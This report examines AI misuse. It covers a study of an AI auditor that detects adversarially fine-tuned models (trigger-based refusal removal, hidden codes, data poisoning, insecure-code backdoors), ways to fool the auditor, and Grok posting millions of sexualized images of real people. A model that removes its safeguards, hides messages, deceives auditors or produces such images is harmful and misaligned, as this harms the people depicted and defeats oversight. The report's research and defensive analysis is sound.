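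Both assumptions are realistic, so the argument holds for filters that judge single items. It doesn't rule out checking who the customer is or examining a whole job at once. Davies and colleagues expect examining whole jobs to be difficult, because datasets can be very large and a customer's requests can include many unrelated, harmless ones.

### An AI that audits the whole job

In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) tested a way to examine the whole fine-tuning job. They gave Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 access to the training data, the original model and the fine-tuned model, and told it to investigate and give the job a risk score from 0 to 10. Claude could read training examples, question both models and compare their answers. It could also run the test of 330 harmful requests that Qi and colleagues had used, or adapt that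 test to what it found in the data. The more capable Claude Opus 4 was unsuitable as an auditor because its safeguards made it refuse to handle some of the material.

The researchers fine-tuned 13 models through OpenAI's service. Eight of the jobs were hostile:

- Two taught the model to drop its refusals when it received a particular system prompt.
- Two taught it to exchange harmful messages in a hidden code.
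- One mixed 1% of harmful examples into harmless data.
- Two trained it on insecure code, in one case so that it misbehaved only after a trigger phrase.
- One trained it on lists of numbers written by a misaligned model, which can pass on the misalignment.

The five harmless jobs each used a different dataset: two general collections of instructions and answers, a set of questions about proteins and disease, text in Kashmiri, and insecure code presented as teaching material.

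All eight hostile jobs passed OpenAI's checks. The researchers deliberately chose attacks that get past ordinary filters, so the checks may still stop other attacks.

Egler and colleagues audited each model 20 times with each set of tools, which gave 160 audits of hostile models and 100 of harmless ones. They then set the cut-off score at different levels. A lower cut-off catches more hostile models but also flags more harmless ones. The table gives the share of hostile audits that the auditor flagged at three false-alarm rates:

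| What the auditor could use | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| The standard test of harmful requests | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training examples | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training examples and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Training examples, questions and an adapted test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, plus summaries of all the data and a programming tool | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

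Questioning the models without seeing their training data was almost useless. Several of the hostile models misbehaved only when someone addressed them in a particular way, which the auditor could learn only from the training examples. A fixed set of test questions has the same weakness, which helps explain how these models passed OpenAI's test.

The auditor's best detection rate was 56.2%, with the full set of tools and a cut-off score of 9, so it missed the problem in 70 of the 160 audits of hostile models. It caught each of the eight hostile models at least once, but did worst on the one trained on lists of numbers, where the data contained no visible sign of harm. When it did flag that model, it was often because of the wording of the prompts. It also struggled to read one of the hidden codes. When only 1% of the examples were harmful, it mostly missed them until it received summaries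 of the whole dataset.

### Harmless jobs that looked dangerous

The auditor also gave some of the harmless models high scores, with some justification. The model trained on Kashmiri sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were barely coherent. The model trained on teaching material could supply insecure code to anyone who asked.

Egler and colleagues labelled fine-tuning jobs by the purpose of their training data, but the auditor judged how dangerous the finished model was. Harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals, so a company can reasonably block any dangerous model but should ban only customers who meant harm.

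Giving the auditor more tools made this problem worse, because a capable auditor that keeps trying can get even a harmless model to misbehave. With the full set of tools, a cut-off strict enough to remove every false alarm would have reduced detection from 56.2% to 6.2%.

The researchers got better results by having one auditor review the reports of ten others and investigate further where necessary. Using only training examples and questions, this arrangement caught 49.4% of hostile models with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single auditor. But the company has to pay for eleven audits instead of one, and the researchers already considered cost an obstacle.

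Customers who know about the auditor may also try to fool it. They could use codes it can't read, or fill the training data with notes telling it that everything is harmless, a form of prompt injection. The researchers tried and failed to distract it, but they thought a more skilled attacker might succeed. None of their eight hostile jobs used the method of Davies and colleagues, so the study doesn't show whether an auditor would catch it. A stronger model than Sonnet 4, which dates from 2025, would probably find more.

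### What a 1% false-alarm rate means for 1,000 jobs

Suppose a service receives 1,000 jobs, of which 5 are hostile, and runs one audit on each with the full set of tools. On average, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 2.8 | 2.2 | 5 |
| Harmless | 10 | 985 | 995 |
| Total | 12.8 | 987.2 | 1,000 |

Only about 22% of the flagged jobs would be hostile. In general, if h is the share of jobs that are hostile, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is

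hd / (hd + (1 − h)f)

In this example, the share of flags that are correct is 0.00281 / (0.00281 + 0.00995), or 0.22. That share depends heavily on h, the fraction of jobs that are hostile, which no company seems to have published. If 50 of the 1,000 jobs were hostile, about three-quarters of the flags would be correct.

The 1% false-alarm rate is uncertain because it comes from a single false alarm in 100 audits of five models. If the true rate were 4%, 100 audits would still produce at most one false alarm about one time in eleven. At that rate, the service would flag about 40 harmless jobs along with the three hostile ones. The researchers also chose the cut-off after seeing these scores, which tends to make the rate look lower than it would be on new jobs.

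The 56% could be wrong in either direction. Many real offenders might upload openly harmful examples, which a simple data filter would catch before any audit. Others might use only the methods the auditor is worst at detecting.

An audit like this would still be useful for choosing which jobs a person should review. It would cut the number from 1,000 to 13, and a job that passed would have a 0.2% chance of being hostile instead of 0.5%. According to OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program*, customers trained hundreds of thousands of models between August 2023 and April 2024. Auditing even 200,000 of them would have raised about 2,000 false alarms, or eight or nine a day. A small team could have handled that, but it would have had to read customers' data. Amazon promises that nobody will read what its customers send to a model or get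 back, and Microsoft keeps only the verdict from its evaluation.

Rejecting every flagged job automatically would avoid the privacy problem, but would turn away about ten honest customers for every three hostile ones. A rejected hostile customer could also try again. If each attempt had the same 56% chance of detection, a customer who submitted three hostile jobs would have an 82% chance of getting at least one past the auditor. The company could prevent this by banning customers after one flag, but most of the banned customers would be honest, and the hostile ones could return with new accounts unless the company checked their identities.

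Honest customers run into unreliable checks too. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer reported that a model had failed the safety test even though an earlier model trained on the same data with the same settings had passed. The data contained only questions about data analysis and plans for answering them. Someone replied that OpenAI had released an update to stop this from happening again.

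### How OpenAI is closing its service

OpenAI is withdrawing "self-serve" fine-tuning, which customers can start without talking to its staff, in three steps:

| Date | Who can no longer start a training job |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organizations that had never fine-tuned a model |
| 2 July 2026 | Organizations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days |
| 6 January 2027 | All remaining customers |

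Customers can keep using a model they have fine-tuned until OpenAI retires the original model it came from, which for most will be soon. In April 2026 OpenAI set 23 October as the removal date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano. On 14 October it announced that it would shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions on 14 January 2027, along with the models fine-tuned from them. A customer who trains one of these models on the last permitted day will have about a week to use it. OpenAI says some customers may be able to keep a retired model by arranging dedicated computing capacity.

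The closure surprised some customers. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a discussion on the company's forum, one asked whether the money spent on a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini had been wasted. Another expected at least six months' notice before GPT-4.1 shut down. OpenAI gave three months' notice, although its policy sets a six-month minimum for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires a faster timetable.

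### The reasons OpenAI gave

Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, quotes OpenAI's email to developers. OpenAI wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 were much better at following instructions and formats, that writing a good prompt had become cheaper and faster than fine-tuning, and that it was seeing "fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". The quoted passages don't mention misuse.

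This explanation is plausible because in 2024 OpenAI advertised fine-tuning as a way to control the structure and tone of answers and make a model follow complicated instructions, and a newer model can often do both from a system prompt. Rinat Abdullin, an AI consultant whom Sawers quotes, thinks fine-tuning works but requires too much money and time from companies and their customers compared with the alternatives. He also calls it risky but doesn't specify the risk. Customers on the forum suspected that OpenAI wanted to save money or computing power, which would fit the same explanation.

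The timetable doesn't suggest an emergency either. OpenAI shut out new customers first, which a company worried about misuse by newcomers might do, but so would any company winding down a product. It let active customers continue training for another eight months, which would be a strange response to serious abuse.

The first step of the withdrawal did more to keep out hostile newcomers than any check on training data could, because from 7 May someone who opened an account to remove a model's safety training could not start a fine-tuning job. But this probably prevented little harm, since people could download open-weight models that were about as capable.

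### Where customers can go

Several competitors have continued to offer fine-tuning. Google still provided instructions for fine-tuning Gemini in July 2026. Sawers reported in May that Amazon still offered it for Claude. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) calls Bedrock the only fully managed service for fine-tuning Claude models, and Haiku was the smallest Claude 3 model. Microsoft still offered fine-tuning in May, including for open-weight models from Mistral, Alibaba, Meta and OpenAI.

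Customers who leave OpenAI can take their training data but not the trained model. To fine-tune another model, they have to pay for training again and check whether the new model does the job as well. If they switch to prompts instead, every request may have to include the instructions and examples that fine-tuning had built into the model. Prompting works well for a format or a tone, but it may work less well for a task like Anthropic's comment moderation, where fine-tuning greatly improved accuracy.

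Some users will download an open-weight model and fine-tune it on their own computers. They can keep the model for as long as they like, and no company can block the job by mistake. But nobody else will test the model once it is finished.

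## Grok's image editor: misuse on a mass scale

In late December 2025, users of the social network X asked its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, mostly women, and Grok posted the results publicly. Anyone on X could do this by typing one sentence, whereas misusing a fine-tuning service takes training data, a payment card and time. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and The New York Times estimated that at least 41% were sexualized images of women. X took about two weeks to partly control the practice on its own site. Consumer groups had warned about this danger four months before the misuse began.

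### One sentence under someone else's photograph

Elon Musk's company xAI made Grok and owned X, so it was both developer and deployer. People on X can mention @Grok in a reply, and the chatbot answers in the same thread. Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, reports that many people complained after X added an "edit image" button in late December (29 December, according to The Independent). Users could now alter a photograph someone else had posted by typing what they wanted changed. If they asked through the @Grok account, the altered picture appeared publicly in the thread.

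Grok's image editor was in effect a template, with the photograph as the fixed part and the user's request filling the blank. Chevrolet had chosen the fixed parts of its Tahoe ads, so a user's hostile caption mainly embarrassed the company. On X, the fixed part was a picture of a person who had not agreed to have it edited, and she suffered most of the harm.

Users usually mentioned @Grok under other people's posts. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the research group AI Forensics, draws on 50,000 posts that mentioned @Grok between 25 December and 1 January. About 95% were replies, and 97.5% of those replies were under another person's post. Many of the posts were ordinary questions, but at least a quarter were requests for an image.

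The public setting also removed most of the work. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, list what someone previously had to do to make and spread such a picture:

1. Find a suitable tool, such as a "nudify" app.
2. Obtain a photograph of the target and upload it.
3. Generate the picture in private.
4. Post it somewhere else.

Each step took some effort, and a person could stop after making the picture and not publish it. On X, a single reply both made the picture and published it. The reply also showed other users a request that worked, much as Tay's public replies had done.

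### The surge after 31 December

On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that interest in the editor surged that day. Grok had posted 311,762 images in the previous nine days, or about 35,000 a day. It posted fourteen times as many, about 490,000 a day, in the nine days beginning 31 December.

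The edit button alone probably doesn't explain the timing of the surge. It had been available for two days when the surge began, and even if Grok had made all 311,762 earlier images on those two days, the daily rate would have been less than a third of the rate that followed. Musk's post may have started the surge, or users may already have been copying each other. More people were also free to spend time on X over the New Year holiday.

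Many people took part in the surge. Bouchaud also collected 20,000 images made by Grok and found that 8,500 different users had requested them, fewer than three each on average. Banning the most active accounts would therefore have solved only part of the problem.

### Three counts of the images

AI Forensics, The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, each estimated how many of Grok's images were sexualized. The CCDH classed 12,995 of 20,000 sampled images as sexualized, including 101 that probably showed children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

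| | AI Forensics | The New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 25 December to 1 January | 31 December to 8 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| Images examined | 20,000 | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | 20,000, chosen at random |
| What counted | Anyone in minimal clothing, such as underwear or a bikini | Sexualized images of women | Anyone in revealing clothing or a sexual pose |
| Method | One AI model, plus a manual check of 100 images | Two AI models, plus a manual check of a selection | AI tools and manual review |
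| Share that counted | 53% | At least 41% | 65% |
| All images in the period | No estimate | 4.4 million | 4.6 million |
| Estimated number that counted | No estimate | At least 1.8 million | About 3 million |

The CCDH sampled 20,000 of 4.6 million images, so it multiplied its counts by about 231 to estimate the totals. The 12,995 sexualized images in the sample gave an estimate of about 3 million, and the 101 images of children gave about 23,000. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* converts the first figure to 190 sexualized images a minute.

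### Why the figures differ

Most of the difference comes from what each team counted. In Bouchaud's sample, 81% of the people in minimal clothing appeared to be women, so 43% of all images showed women in minimal clothing. That is very close to the 41% reported by The New York Times, which counted only women. The CCDH also counted men and children, and it considered poses as well as clothing. Musk's picture of himself in a bikini would count as "sexualized" under the CCDH's definition and as "minimal clothing" under Bouchaud's, but The New York Times would not count it.

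The two totals are more consistent than they seem, because the CCDH's period includes two extra days, both from before the surge, when Grok was posting far fewer images.

Sampling error is small. For a random sample of 20,000 with a share of 65%, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 / 20,000) ≈ 0.007

or 0.7 percentage points, about 30,000 images out of 3 million. The estimate for children is less precise because it rests on only 101 images. Chance alone could put the true number anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

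Errors in judging the images could be much larger. Bouchaud's manual check of 100 images agreed with the AI model, but a sample that small can confirm a figure of 53% only to within about ten points. Age is especially hard to judge from a picture. Bouchaud reports that 2% of the images showed people who looked 18 or younger, in any kind of clothing. He looked through these by hand and found 30 that showed girls or young women in minimal clothing, or 0.15% of the sample. The CCDH's 0.5% is more than three times as high. At Bouchaud's rate, 4.6 million images would include about 7,000 of these instead of 23,000. The two teams used different definitions and dates, so neither figure disproves the other.

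None of the three counts measured consent. Some users altered pictures of themselves, and a few of the people shown may have been invented. The number of people whose pictures others sexualized without permission is therefore lower than these totals suggest, but probably not by much, because users rarely called on Grok under their own posts.

Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports that the researcher Genevieve Oh examined everything @Grok posted over 24 hours and found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour. According to TechSpot, the other leading sites for such material averaged 79. The New York Times's estimate works out to a similar rate for Grok, about 8,300 an hour. At that rate, Grok needed little more than five hours to pass 43,000, the number of videos that Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake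 sexual videos of real people, held at its peak in 2023. Videos take much more work to make than pictures, but part of the reason Grok produced so many images is that making them took almost no work.

All these shares are far above the 0.27% of chatbots in OpenAI's GPT Store that Shen and colleagues judged to be misused. Grok's users could request an edit in one sentence and had an audience immediately, whereas making a chatbot takes some thought and an abusive one may never find an audience. Many of Grok's users had also probably come to try this kind of misuse.

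### What X changed in January

The first sign of a response was a post from Grok's account, which Fatimah quotes: "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them." A chatbot writes that account's posts, so this was weak evidence that the company was fixing the safeguards.

X then limited image generation through @Grok to paying users. Conger and colleagues date this to 8 January, but most accounts give 9 January. The limit greatly reduced the number of images, but *The Grok Nudify Controversy* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) pointed out that undressing people in photographs was still possible. Virginia's attorney general later argued that the limit had simply made the abuse profitable.

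On 14 January, X added technical restrictions and announced that the @Grok account would no longer produce images of real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis" for any user. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that images of people in minimal clothing had fallen from about half of Grok's output to below 10% by 13 and 14 January.

Charging for a tool reduces how many images people make, but it lowers the abusive share only if paying users are less likely than others to request abusive images. They may well be, since a payment card can identify them. Still, such a large fall in the share suggests that X had started blocking requests by the time it announced the new rule.

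The new rule had gaps. Conger and colleagues found that Grok now ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Coca-Cola's blocklist for personalized bottles had the same weakness. South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* also reports that 29% of the sexualized images of children in the CCDH's sample were still on X on 15 January.

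The largest gap in the January restrictions was that they did not cover Grok's own website and app. AI Forensics reported that people could use these to make images far more explicit than X had ever allowed. On 19 January it was still finding images of people who appeared to be minors, which it sent to French regulators. Users of the website and app worked in private, so nobody outside the company could count what they made, and the fall below 10% applies only to the part of Grok that researchers could see.

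### What remained in February and March

Fontana and colleagues measured the misuse that remained on X after the restrictions. They sampled about two million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March. Grok had made an image in 51,477 of them, and the images from 50,041 could still be retrieved. The researchers used an AI model, Qwen3.5, to search for conversations in which a user had asked for an intimate image of a real person without that person's consent and Grok had made one. The model flagged 2,643. About 1,500 remained after the researchers added human judgments, or roughly 3% of the image conversations.

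That correction is a reason to be cautious about the January counts, which also relied heavily on AI models. But detecting a bikini is easier for a model than classifying whether somebody consented, so the earlier counts probably contain fewer errors of this kind. Because the definitions differ, the drop from "below 10%" to 3% also may not be a real improvement.

The 3% figure could be too low, because users or X had removed some images before the researchers saw them, and abusive images were the most likely to be removed. Even if all 1,436 missing conversations had been abusive, the share would have been only 5.7%.

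The abuse looks rarer still as a share of all Grok use. Image conversations were only about 2.5% of the sample, so the 1,500 cases come to 0.07% of all conversations. X could truthfully call the problem very rare by counting every conversation, though it could also be called common among image conversations. These percentages don't measure the harm to women who found such pictures under their own posts.

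Most cases involved a series of small changes to clothing or pose, which are harder to block than a direct request for nudity. About 86% of the conversations targeted one person, and 81% of the targets appeared to be women. Celebrities made up 24% and private individuals 23%. The rest included politicians and people who post videos or pictures for a living.

Other tests found that the restrictions were incomplete. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters investigation in which Grok still made sexualized images after users told it that the people shown had not consented. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that such images of famous women were still available months later.

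### How xAI and Musk explained it

The company has consistently blamed the users. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes an early January statement in which X promised consequences for anyone who used Grok to make illegal content. In July xAI sued a South Carolina man, accusing him of making child sexual abuse material with Grok. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* that xAI was also defending itself then against lawsuits in which the plaintiffs held the company responsible.

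xAI is now part of SpaceX, under the name SpaceX Super Intelligence. In November it called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent" and added that explicit images of real people made without their consent had no place on X or in Grok either. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, quotes the rest of its defence. The people responsible had deliberately broken the terms of service and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards", and the company had "acted promptly" to tighten its protections.

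Musk's own tone in January was lighter. Harrison Dupré writes that Musk first responded by laughing at the images. The news site Indicator counted at least 30 posts on 7 and 8 January in which he celebrated Grok's growth or features. NYU Stern's centre quotes him calling attempts to stop the images an "excuse for censorship". He may have meant that governments were using the scandal to control X, which he could believe without approving of the images.

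In the first two weeks, people mostly typed plain requests in public and Grok carried them out, so they had nothing to circumvent. Bouchaud thought some requests were worded explicitly enough to show that X was not filtering them properly. The company is right that some users worked around its safeguards, and Virginia's own lawsuit describes users openly trading jailbreaks for Grok. It is also right that users chose to make these requests, and that many were probably breaking the law.

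It is also hard to accept that X acted "promptly." X introduced technical restrictions 16 days after launching the feature, whereas Microsoft withdrew Tay after 16 hours. The New York Times estimated that the surge added about 200,000 sexualized images of women each day. X could have switched the editor off while fixing it, and people would have lost very little.

The company's safety team for Grok had only two or three members for most of 2025, according to internal documents reported by The Washington Post and cited in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). The company sends reports to the US clearing house for child abuse material, but Harrison Dupré writes that more than 90% of them lacked the information the clearing house needed to act, according to the clearing house itself.

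These uses count as adversarial repurposing only if xAI would have rejected them. It forbade sexual images of children, so those clearly count. Editing a stranger's holiday photograph to show them in a bikini is a less clear case. Musk had just shared a similar picture of himself, xAI had advertised Grok as willing to answer "spicy questions", and X did not announce a rule against such edits until 14 January. Virginia's attorney general argues that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature". If he is right, some of these users were doing roughly what the company expected.

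### The warning of August 2025

xAI had released Grok Imagine, a tool for making images and short videos, on 4 August 2025. Users could turn an image the tool had made into a video in one of four styles, including "Spicy". The next day, a journalist at The Verge reported that it had given her nude videos of the singer Taylor Swift, although she hadn't asked for nudity.

On 14 August, 15 organizations asked US authorities to investigate. Their letter, Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI's "Grok Imagine"* (2025), explains that the "Spicy" option did not yet work on uploaded photographs. The groups warned that xAI could remove this limit at any moment, which "would unleash a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes". They expected xAI to do so because the company and Musk had a habit of dropping safeguards in the name of free speech.

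In this unusually specific warning, the groups named the company, the product, the change that would cause the trouble and the kind of harm that would follow. The word "unleash" suggests they also expected the harm to come quickly, which it did. They gave no date and no estimate of scale beyond "torrent", and they did not foresee that Grok would post the pictures as replies under the originals. They were also writing about a video option, whereas most of the abuse in December involved still pictures and a different button.

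The prediction stands out more in hindsight than it did at the time. The same letter also includes complaints about age checks that were easy to pass, photographs in the training data and the danger of blackmail, and a reader in August could not have known which of these would matter most. But xAI only needed to check what had happened with every other tool that let people edit photographs of strangers before allowing it too.

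Researchers had already described dozens of websites and apps that existed only to undress people in photographs. According to the coalition's letter, 38 US states had banned AI-generated intimate images made without consent, and in May 2025 the federal Take It Down Act made it a crime to publish them. Legislators probably passed these laws because people were already making such images.

Fontana and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers reported intimate images on X as posted without consent. X removed none of them within three weeks, but it quickly took down images that the researchers reported for copyright infringement instead. Anyone who read that study could have predicted that victims of a new image tool would have trouble getting pictures removed from X.

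The EU's Digital Services Act also required X to look for such risks. Vergnolle examined the three annual risk reports that X had produced under the act and found that none assessed Grok. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that the reports should have covered Grok because it was either part of X's service or closely enough related to it. Her article is an opinion piece based on a study she has not yet published.

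In January the CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, accused Musk of ignoring the "predictable damage" the feature would cause. The August letter supports his claim that the misuse was predictable, including roughly what form it would take, but nobody seems to have predicted that it would make up about half of everything the tool produced.

### Investigations and lawsuits

Governments reacted within days. On 2 January, French ministers reported X to prosecutors and to the country's media regulator, and India gave X 72 hours to explain what it was doing. Indonesia and Malaysia restricted access to Grok over the weekend of 10 January. These temporary bans came only days before X's technical restrictions and may have hastened them. The United States did much less at first. Bloomberg's *Grok's Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) reported on 19 January that Grok was still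 operating there with little government intervention.

The formal investigations have been slow. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened one in January and can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. By 14 October, Ofcom was deciding whether X had broken the law. It had also narrowed the case to illegal content and the handling of complaints, after X changed its systems to keep pornography from users who had not verified their age. The European Commission opened an investigation early in 2026, and on 3 December Vergnolle was still waiting for the outcome.

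Some of the people pictured have gone to court. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in January over explicit images of her. Three teenagers in Tennessee also sued, and one of them alleges that abusers used her school yearbook and homecoming photographs. *Elon Musk's Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports further claims in November from people who say Grok made naked images from photographs of them as children.

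On 23 November the states of Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies under their consumer protection laws. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) describes the Virginia case in detail. Virginia alleges that the companies left out safeguards that most major AI developers use, and that X misled the public in January about how well its new restrictions worked. The state also quotes Grok's published system prompt, which instructed the model to "assume good intent" and not to assume that words such as "teenage" or "girl" necessarily meant someone was underage.

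If a court accepts this, the system prompt will be important evidence because somebody at the company wrote it. A model's training, by contrast, can fail in ways its developer did not choose.

Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation, so the total depends almost entirely on what the court counts as one violation. A thousand violations would cost $2.5 million, which is trivial for SpaceX, and a million would cost $2.5 billion. The state's case is about misleading consumers, so the number of violations may have little to do with the number of images.

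### The European ban on "nudification"

A new prohibition in the EU's AI Act took effect on 2 December 2026 (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). It bans AI systems that make realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without the person's explicit consent. It also bans systems that make child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

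Read literally, the part about adults would leave out much of what happened in January. A picture of a woman in a bikini shows neither intimate parts nor a sexual act, and pictures like that make up a large part of all three counts. A regulator might read the words more broadly, and X's own rule against revealing clothing is already stricter than the literal text.

Kitson (2026) explains in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that companies can still offer image tools in Europe with adequate technical safeguards, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection. General image editors can therefore stay on the market, unlike apps that exist only to undress people.

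NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) found on 3 December that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU despite the ban. One day is too short to judge a law, but earlier evidence isn't encouraging. Fontana and colleagues cite a study that found a new US law had not reduced activity on three forums where people make these images.

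The law is easier to enforce against X than against those sites. X has a known owner, advertisers and a large European business that could be fined, and it had already cut the abuse sharply in January once it decided to.

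## Safeguards any deployer can use, and what each one misses

X introduced several restrictions on Grok's image editor within a week, so nobody can tell how much each one reduced the abuse. Most were versions of safeguards that any deployer can use, such as menus, filters and an off switch. Each safeguard misses some misuse and makes the tool less useful to honest users. European law has required adequate safeguards for image tools since 2 December 2026.

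### Menus, length limits and approved answers

A deployer can start by limiting what users can customize. OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, a guide for companies that build on its models, suggests menus of vetted entries instead of open text boxes, and caps on the length of both user inputs and model outputs. It also recommends answering from approved material where possible, such as by directing a customer to the closest existing help article. Burger King's chicken worked in a similar way, responding to users' typed commands with prerecorded videos.

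Menus can still allow a lot of variety. Suppose the greeting-card company offers 20 occasions, 10 tones, 30 relationships and 100 hobbies. Customers can order 600,000 different cards (20 × 10 × 30 × 100), but an employee has only 160 entries to check. Some entries are harmless on their own but make a nasty card together, such as "condolences" and "sarcastic". The employee can find those by also checking the 200 pairs of occasion and tone. No menu prevents the model from writing something cruel by accident.

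Length limits do less against deliberate misuse, because harmful text can be short. Most slurs are a single word, and a dozen words were enough to turn a Tahoe commercial into criticism of the car. OpenAI recommends limiting input length mainly as a defence against prompt injection, and gives no measurements of how well it works.

Menus limit what honest customers can choose. A grandmother who keeps bees gets a card about gardening if beekeeping isn't on the list, and a menu of common names leaves out everyone with a rare name. A company that lets people build chatbots can't use menus for the instructions at all, because its product depends on customers writing their own.

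A deployer can restrict whichever setting does the most harm. On X, that was the choice of photograph. If Grok had edited only pictures that users had posted themselves, users could still have typed any request, but they could not have altered a stranger's picture with a single reply to her post. A determined user could have copied the picture and reposted it, but that would have taken more effort, and the result would not have appeared under her own post.

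### Review before publication

A reviewer who checks each item before it appears can catch problems that menus and word lists miss. One employee doing this would probably have stopped Gawker's bot within two lines of *Mein Kampf*. But the review only works if the reviewer sees the right material. OpenAI advises giving people who check a model's output whatever they need to verify it, such as the original notes behind a summary. A reviewer of a custom chatbot therefore needs to see its system prompt, attached files and outside connections as well as its public listing.

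Reviewing every custom chatbot is difficult because there are so many. Users made three million GPTs in two months, and reading them all at three minutes each would have taken 150,000 hours, the work of about 430 full-time people over those two months. Most builders never published theirs, so a company that reviews only public chatbots needs far fewer people.

A deployer can save more work by reviewing chatbots only when they become popular. If someone had to review every chatbot at its thousandth conversation, a reviewer would have seen the most popular misused chatbot in Shen and colleagues' collection long before it reached 300,000 conversations. The same rule would not have helped Drew Crecente, who was hurt by the mere existence of a chatbot imitating his daughter.

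The company also has to repeat the review whenever a builder changes an approved item. Reviewers disagree, as the three people who labelled answers for Rodriguez and colleagues did. Honest users have to wait for approval, which matters little for a printed bottle but would spoil a live conversation. Reviewers also have to read whatever people send.

### Whose name goes on the result

A deployer can avoid appearing to endorse what users make by labeling the result as a user's work, publishing it from the user's account, leaving off the logo, or sending it only to the person who ordered it. This is one likely reason Chevrolet's campaign survived its critics and Coca-Cola's did not.

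Labeling outputs "made by a user" places almost no burden on honest users, though the company loses some of the publicity it may have wanted. But anyone can crop the label out of a screenshot, as Tay's users did with their own commands.

Labeling outputs with the name of the user who requested them mainly protects the company. If Grok's pictures had carried those names, xAI's reputation would have suffered less, but the women pictured would have been no better off. The label also doesn't shift legal responsibility to the user in Europe, because duties under the AI Act depend on whose name is on the system, not whose name is on each picture.

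### Logins, payment and gradual release

OpenAI advises deployers to make users register, perhaps through an existing Google or Facebook account, and says that requiring a credit card or identity document reduces the risk further. Registration lets the deployer close the account of a user who misuses the tool. Requiring a payment card makes it harder for that user to return under another name, and a user who has shown a passport has reason to worry that the police could identify them.

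When X limited image generation to paying users, the number of pictures fell sharply, but paying users could still use the tool to undress people. Identity checks deter people who know they are doing something wrong and fear the consequences. They do little about someone who considers the misuse a joke, or whose real name is already on the account. They also exclude some honest users, including people without a card and people with good reason to stay anonymous, such as a woman asking a chatbot how to leave a violent husband. The company also ends up holding identity documents that thieves would want to steal.

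Gradual release limits how much harm a mistake can do. The New York Times's count implies that Grok made about 200,000 sexualized images of women a day during the surge. If X had first given the editor to 1% of its users, Grok would have made around 2,000 a day, or even fewer, since users would have had fewer examples to copy. That is still a great deal of harm, but X could have seen how people were using the editor before releasing it to everyone else.

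A trial without any misuse proves little, however. If 1,000 people try a tool and none misuses it, the true rate of misuse could still be 0.3%, or 3,000 people in a million. Trial users may also behave better than the public, especially if the company chose them. Microsoft's good experience with XiaoIce in China similarly misled it about Tay.

### A filter that is usually wrong when it objects

Filters are the cheapest way to check everything, and OpenAI offers deployers one for free. As with audits of fine-tuning jobs, the rarer misuse is, the larger the share of flags that are false alarms.

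Take the 755,297 chatbots that Shen and colleagues collected, and assume that the 2,051 they judged to be misused were the only ones. Suppose a filter catches 95% of misused chatbots and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misused | 1,948 | 103 | 2,051 |
| Harmless | 15,065 | 738,181 | 753,246 |
| Total | 17,013 | 738,284 | 755,297 |

The filter flags about 17,000 chatbots, of which only about 11% are misused. If the company automatically removed every flagged chatbot, it would take down nearly eight harmless chatbots for every misused one.

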